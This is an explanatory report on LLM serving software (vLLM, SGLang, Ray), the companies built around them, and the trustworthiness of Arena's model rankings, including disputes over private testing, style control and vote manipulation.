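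vLLM's developers kept paging and improved the code around it. FlashAttention-3 later gained support for paged memory, and vLLM's rewritten engine, V1, uses it. Gordić (2025), in *Inside vLLM*, a detailed walkthrough of V1, still lists paged attention among the fundamentals, alongside newer features such as prefix caching.

### SGLang and shared beginnings

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache for the beginning of a text in case another request starts the same way. In 2023 vLLM could do this for prompts the operator had chosen in advance. *SGLang* (2023) made it automatic. SGLang is a rival serving system. Lianmin Zheng, who co-led the Chatbot Arena paper, also led the SGLang paper, and Stoica co-authored it.

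SGLang keeps the cache in a tree after a request finishes. Texts with the same beginning share a branch until the first token that differs. SGLang matches each new request against the tree, and the model processes only the tokens after the matching part. When memory fills up, SGLang deletes the branches that have been unused for the longest time.

This especially helps agents because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. If the history is 20,000 tokens long and the latest step adds 500, the model processes 500 tokens instead of 20,500.

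But changing one token near the start makes all the cached keys and values after it unusable, because each depends on all the text before it. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a patch to SGLang that also reuses the entries for text that follows an edit. These entries are approximations, because the model computed them before the edit. The patch keeps them within one session and out of the shared tree. According to the paper, much of the benefit should carry over to ordinary reasoning models, where the serving software often removes the model's reasoning from the history between turns.

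vLLM now has prefix caching and its rivals have paging, so the systems have become much more alike. Which is faster depends on the model, the hardware and how much the prompts overlap. Tahhan (2026), in *Local inference and benchmarking with Red Hat AI Inference*, therefore shows developers how to deploy vLLM and benchmark it on their own machines before they scale up.

### Ray's tasks and actors

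vLLM manages the memory of the GPUs it has been given. Ray finds those GPUs across a cluster, or group of connected machines, and starts the programs that use them.

Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2017) designed Ray for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, as Google's AlphaGo did with the game of Go. Such a program runs huge numbers of simulations, trains on the results, and uses what it has learned to choose its next actions. Each existing tool handled one part of this process, so researchers kept building their own systems from scratch.

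A programmer marks an ordinary Python function as remote, and Ray can then run it on any machine in the cluster. Each run is called a task. Tasks keep nothing in memory afterwards, so Ray can put them wherever there is room and run them again if a machine fails. An actor is a process that stays alive and keeps its state between calls, such as a simulator in the middle of a game or a model loaded onto a GPU. Actors handle small updates efficiently, but they are harder than tasks to move and to recover after a failure.

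Calling a task or an actor immediately returns a future, a placeholder for the result. The program can pass the future to another task before the result exists, and Ray starts that task once its inputs are ready. In the paper's example, ten actors each hold a simulator and need one GPU. In each of 100 rounds, all ten try out the current strategy, and the program passes their futures to a task that needs two GPUs and improves the strategy. The programmer specifies how many GPUs each task or actor needs, but not which machine runs it. In the team's tests, Ray handled more than 1.8 million tasks a second.

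The same approach works for a model too large for one machine. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each. Its weights take 1,000 GB, but a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB. Two such machines have 1,280 GB, and serving the model could go like this:

1. Ray reserves all 16 GPUs as a group. It reserves all of them or none, so half a model never sits waiting for the rest. (This feature came after the 2017 paper.)
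2. vLLM starts a worker on each GPU as a Ray actor.
3. One machine takes the first half of the model's layers and the other takes the second half. Within each machine, vLLM splits every layer across the eight GPUs, where the connections are fastest.

Each GPU then holds about 62.5 GB of weights and has at most 17.5 GB left for the cache and everything else. vLLM splits the model and runs it, and Ray places the parts on the GPUs. On a single machine, vLLM can run without Ray.

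Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights, so serving and training have to run side by side, much as they did in Ray's 2017 design. Anyscale, the company that grew out of Ray, says developers used Ray to build the GLM, Nemotron, Composer and MAI model families. GLM and Nemotron include open-weight models, so Ray has probably helped produce such models as well as serve them. Anyscale doesn't say how much each family relied on Ray.

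### The ShadowRay dispute

Ray clusters run whatever code people submit, and for years they didn't check who had submitted it. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were mining cryptocurrency and stealing credentials using clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay and reported a second wave in late 2025.

Anyscale disputed that Ray had a vulnerability. It replied that Ray is meant to run code and that, according to the documentation, users should keep clusters inside a protected network. But it released a tool for finding exposed clusters, and Ray's developers later added optional authentication.

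Anyscale described the design accurately, and other cluster software has relied on the same assumption. But many of Ray's users are machine learning researchers who don't normally configure networks, and unsafe defaults are most dangerous for people like them. The dispute also did some harm, because the official record labeled the flaw "disputed" and Oligo found that some security scanners therefore didn't warn about it.

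### Anyscale, Inferact and the PyTorch Foundation

Both projects now belong to the PyTorch Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI software. vLLM joined in May 2025 and Ray that October. By then Ray had 237 million downloads, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025), but automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so it must have far fewer users. The announcement wrongly describes Ray as "originally developed by Anyscale". The 2017 paper came out two years before the company existed, and all eleven authors were at Berkeley.

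Anyscale, which sells a platform for running Ray, raised money at a $1 billion valuation in 2021, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Agrees to Buy Anyscale in Push Into AI Software*. On 30 July 2026, Nscale, a London company that builds data centres and rents out GPUs, announced an agreement to buy Anyscale (Nscale, 2026). The companies didn't disclose the price, but Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of about $1.65 billion. The companies expected to complete the deal in the second half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval. Stoica will remain Anyscale's executive chairman after the sale, according to money.ro's *Ați auzit de Anyscale?* (2026).

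Anyscale reported that its revenue grew by more than 70% in the quarter before the deal, but didn't say from what base. Nscale, the buyer, is also growing quickly, but it lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Deutscher (2026) reported Nscale's results in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* when the company filed to go public in September.

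The main worry about the sale is neutrality. Anyscale's customers run its platform on many clouds, and Nscale, which would own the platform, rents out its own GPUs. Nscale promises that customers will stay free to choose. The foundation gives Ray some protection, since Nscale can't simply take it private. But the foundation doesn't employ Ray's core maintainers at Anyscale, who are among the roughly 200 people due to join Nscale. Futurum Group's *Nscale Acquires Anyscale* asks whether those maintainers will stay and whether rival clouds will work less with the company.

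vLLM got its own company in January 2026. Inferact raised $150 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $800 million. Analytics India Magazine names its founders as the vLLM maintainers Simon Mo, Woosuk Kwon, Kaichao You and Roger Wang, while SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) also puts Stoica on the founding team. Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026) lists the venture arm of Databricks among the investors, so a company Stoica chairs has a stake as well. SGLang's developers have formed a company too, RadixArk, reportedly valued at $400 million, according to Temkin (2026), in *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM*.

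Estimates from around the time of Inferact's launch put the number of GPUs running vLLM at once at more than 400,000. These estimates are rough because anyone can run vLLM without telling its developers. According to Analytics India Magazine, vLLM supports more than 500 model designs, so a developer who releases an open-weight model can expect most users to have software that runs it.

Inferact plans to build a commercial engine, so its engineers will have to decide which improvements go into the free version of vLLM, a choice Databricks also faced with Spark. Inferact has less room to hold back improvements than you might expect from its share of the maintainers, because companies such as Red Hat sell products built on vLLM and have the engineers and a strong reason to keep improving the free version themselves.

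## Can the Arena rankings be trusted?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to seek one, and much of the criticism of Arena is about how they can get one without a better model. Critics have also questioned the voters' judgement, the stability of the rankings and Arena's income from the companies it ranks.

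### Private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and sends them the scores privately. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this allowed a few large companies to test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. They studied 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about two million battles. To identify the unnamed models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025, including the models' answers about who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

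Eight of the thirteen authors, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models appeared in fewer battles than closed models. Their ties to Cohere are a good reason to check their figures, though in its reply Arena mostly disputes what the figures mean.

If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten such versions, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the published score is about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, it is about 20 points too high. A 15-point lead means winning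 only 52% of battles, but near the top of the ranking it can move a model up several places.

Cohere tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was just noise. That's correct. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point difference isn't unusual. But a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise.

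The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the critics chose this variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes come in. Arena's objection to the simulation is fair, and 11 points is a more plausible figure for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

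New votes do remove that part, immediately if Arena discards the old votes but only gradually if it keeps them. If it keeps them and a model is 15 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes reduce the excess to about 7.5 points, and 27,000 reduce it to 1.5. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In this example, 9 of the 15 points would remain when the label came off. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, labels a score "preliminary" until "enough" new votes arrive, but gives no number and doesn't specify whether the test votes still count afterwards.

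New votes can't remove the rest of the gain. If the ten versions really differ, private testing identifies the one Arena's voters like most, and that version keeps its lead however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. That is true if Arena's voters want what other users want, and the practice is fair if every developer has the same chance to test.

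Arena says every developer had the chance to test multiple versions privately, because its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and anyone could submit as many versions as the system could handle. It counted nine private tests for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple versions, so smaller labs may well not have known they could.

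Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena adopted neither rule. A developer can still test multiple versions and withdraw an unreleased one, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

### Unequal data and removed models

Each battle also gives a developer a real user's prompt to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models that were more fully open source received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data, and that the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the critics' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's, so the dispute is mainly about what counts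 as "open source".

Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said in 2025 that it shows new and top-voted models more often because users come to try them. Arena's weighting of the votes keeps this from biasing the scores, but the developers of those models still receive more prompts.

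To estimate how much training on Arena prompts helps a model, the Cohere team trained three copies of one model on the same amount of data, each with a different share from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
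| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment can't show a gain in Arena's votes. ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Some gain on Arena itself still seems likely because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

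Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. The difference is modest, but removing any model creates a statistical problem if users' questions change afterwards. A model removed when most prompts were in English keeps a score based on those prompts, even if it would do much better or worse on today's. In the team's simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the order of the whole ranking. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but doesn't update their old scores.

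### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and promoted the model's second-place ranking on Arena. An "experimental chat version" that Meta hadn't released had earned that rank. The version people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scores are often close together, so the difference in quality may be smaller than 30 places suggests. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed that it wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons.

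In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and that the model's full name included the word "Experimental". Meta later acknowledged, in remarks Willison also quotes, that tuning a version of Maverick to rank "way at the top" had been "relatively easy".

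Arena promised to tighten its rules. Under the current policy, it ranks only models that the public can use, and developers must keep them available for at least 30 days. A developer can get a score up to two weeks before release, but must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can retest it. These rules would probably have caught the Llama 4 switch, but they don't stop a developer from tuning one version for Arena's voters, offering it through a public service, and advertising its rank alongside a different version that most customers use.

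### Length, formatting and style control

Voters tend to prefer longer, well-formatted answers. Long answers look thorough, and headings and lists make them easier to skim when voters are comparing two quickly. In *Does style matter?*, LMSYS (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Style was part of the reason, and the ranking changed once the researchers adjusted for it.

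The adjustment, called style control, adds a term S to the Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

S is the advantage, in points, that A gets from its style in that battle. It depends on how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists. The same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, so the regression can estimate the effect of length separately from the model's quality.

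For example, suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer and the extra length accounts for 40 of those points in the regression, A's adjusted lead is 30 points. A should then win about 54% of battles in which both answers have the same style.

Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. In 2025 LMArena extended the method to emoji and to sentiment, on a scale from very negative to very positive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) cautions that positive sentiment and good answers may occur together for other reasons. The same is true of length. If an answer is longer because it covers something the other one missed, style control takes away credit the model earned.

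The original style control moved the experimental version of Llama 4 only from second to fifth, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The remaining gap could reflect real improvements or other ways of pleasing voters that the adjustment missed, and the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Style control also doesn't account for factual accuracy, so a wrong but convincing answer keeps its advantage.

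### Voters' rising standards

A ranking built on votes could also drift if the voters change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this using 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models whose versions were fixed, such as dated releases and open-weight models. Their regression compares each pair of models only with itself at other times:

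chance of a "both are bad" vote = (a constant for the pair) + b × (months since May 2023)

They estimate b at 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. This is a fast rise, since "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total. For the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair.

Harder questions could have caused the same rise, but it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, though they followed network addresses, which people may share. New voters who arrived later were also harsher on the same models. By August 2024 the typical model would have beaten the typical May 2023 model about 78% of the time, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before.

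This is fairly good news for the rankings. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. This rate had fallen in 2023, although there were far fewer votes then. Voters therefore became harder to please but no worse at identifying the better model. The data end in August 2024, and voters may find today's leading models harder to tell apart.

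### How few votes it takes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

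In both of those votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores. If a model is expected to win 95% of its battles against some opponent, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

| Data | Removals that change the leader | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
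| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena's web development ranking | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The team suggests that MT-bench is more robust because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. With only six models, the leader probably also had a bigger lead. The two GPT-4 versions were almost tied, so a small change could reorder them, though losing two votes at random would almost never do so. The result is a good reason to ignore the order of models that are nearly level, but it doesn't suggest that a 100-point lead is fragile. Confidence intervals help, though the researchers found cases where a model was no longer the sole leader after a few votes were removed, even in rankings based on intervals.

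Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem, since an attacker can choose where to add votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Rui Min and co-authors, which found that a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. So few votes can have an effect because each model has far fewer than the total. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 battles against equally strong opponents. Another 300 wins would raise its win rate to 51.5% and its score by about 10 points.

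Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can often work out which model wrote an answer. A team that included Stoica, Chiang and Angelopoulos showed this in 2025, and proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how often they vote and detecting suspicious votes. These defences make an attack slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop a patient attacker with many accounts who votes normally most of the time. Careless voting does less damage per vote. Huang and colleagues describe another study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

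### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, which gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 the company's annualized revenue was $100 million, up from $30 million in December. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, so this revenue isn't recurring like subscription revenue. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, HedgeCo.Net, 2026).

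Arena therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks. Stoica is the company's chairman, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, so he has a responsibility to the business as well as a scientific interest in the rankings. He also has a commercial interest in open-weight models through Databricks. These are conflicts of interest even if no one acts on them.

Since becoming a company, Arena has promised to remain neutral. Its safeguards include publishing the code that calculates the scores, keeping a public log of changes to the method, and refusing to halt tests of public models. Its policy doesn't identify which developers are customers or describe any separation between the staff who sell evaluations and those who run the rankings.

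Outsiders may also have less data to check than Arena once promised. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its current policy, Arena promises only "a fraction" of the data it collects. With the code and some of the votes, a researcher can check the method, but not whether Arena left out votes that would have changed the result.

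Evidence of bias would have to show that paying Arena improves a developer's rank. For example, a developer's models might start doing better on Arena than in independent comparisons soon after the developer became a customer. Testing for this would require knowing who the customers are and when they started paying. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't settle the question because its data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. The unequal treatment it describes is a reason for closer scrutiny, but it isn't evidence that anyone bought a better rank.

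Money could also affect the rankings without any dishonesty by Arena. A developer that buys detailed feedback from Arena's users can learn what they like and train its next model to match. Voters would prefer the new model, so its rank would rise, while a developer that couldn't afford the feedback would fall behind.

Some potential critics have interests of their own. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell developers human judgements for improving their models. Any of them could gain customers if developers lost confidence in Arena. Cohere, which competes with the other developers in the ranking, would benefit from rules that gave smaller companies more battles and data.
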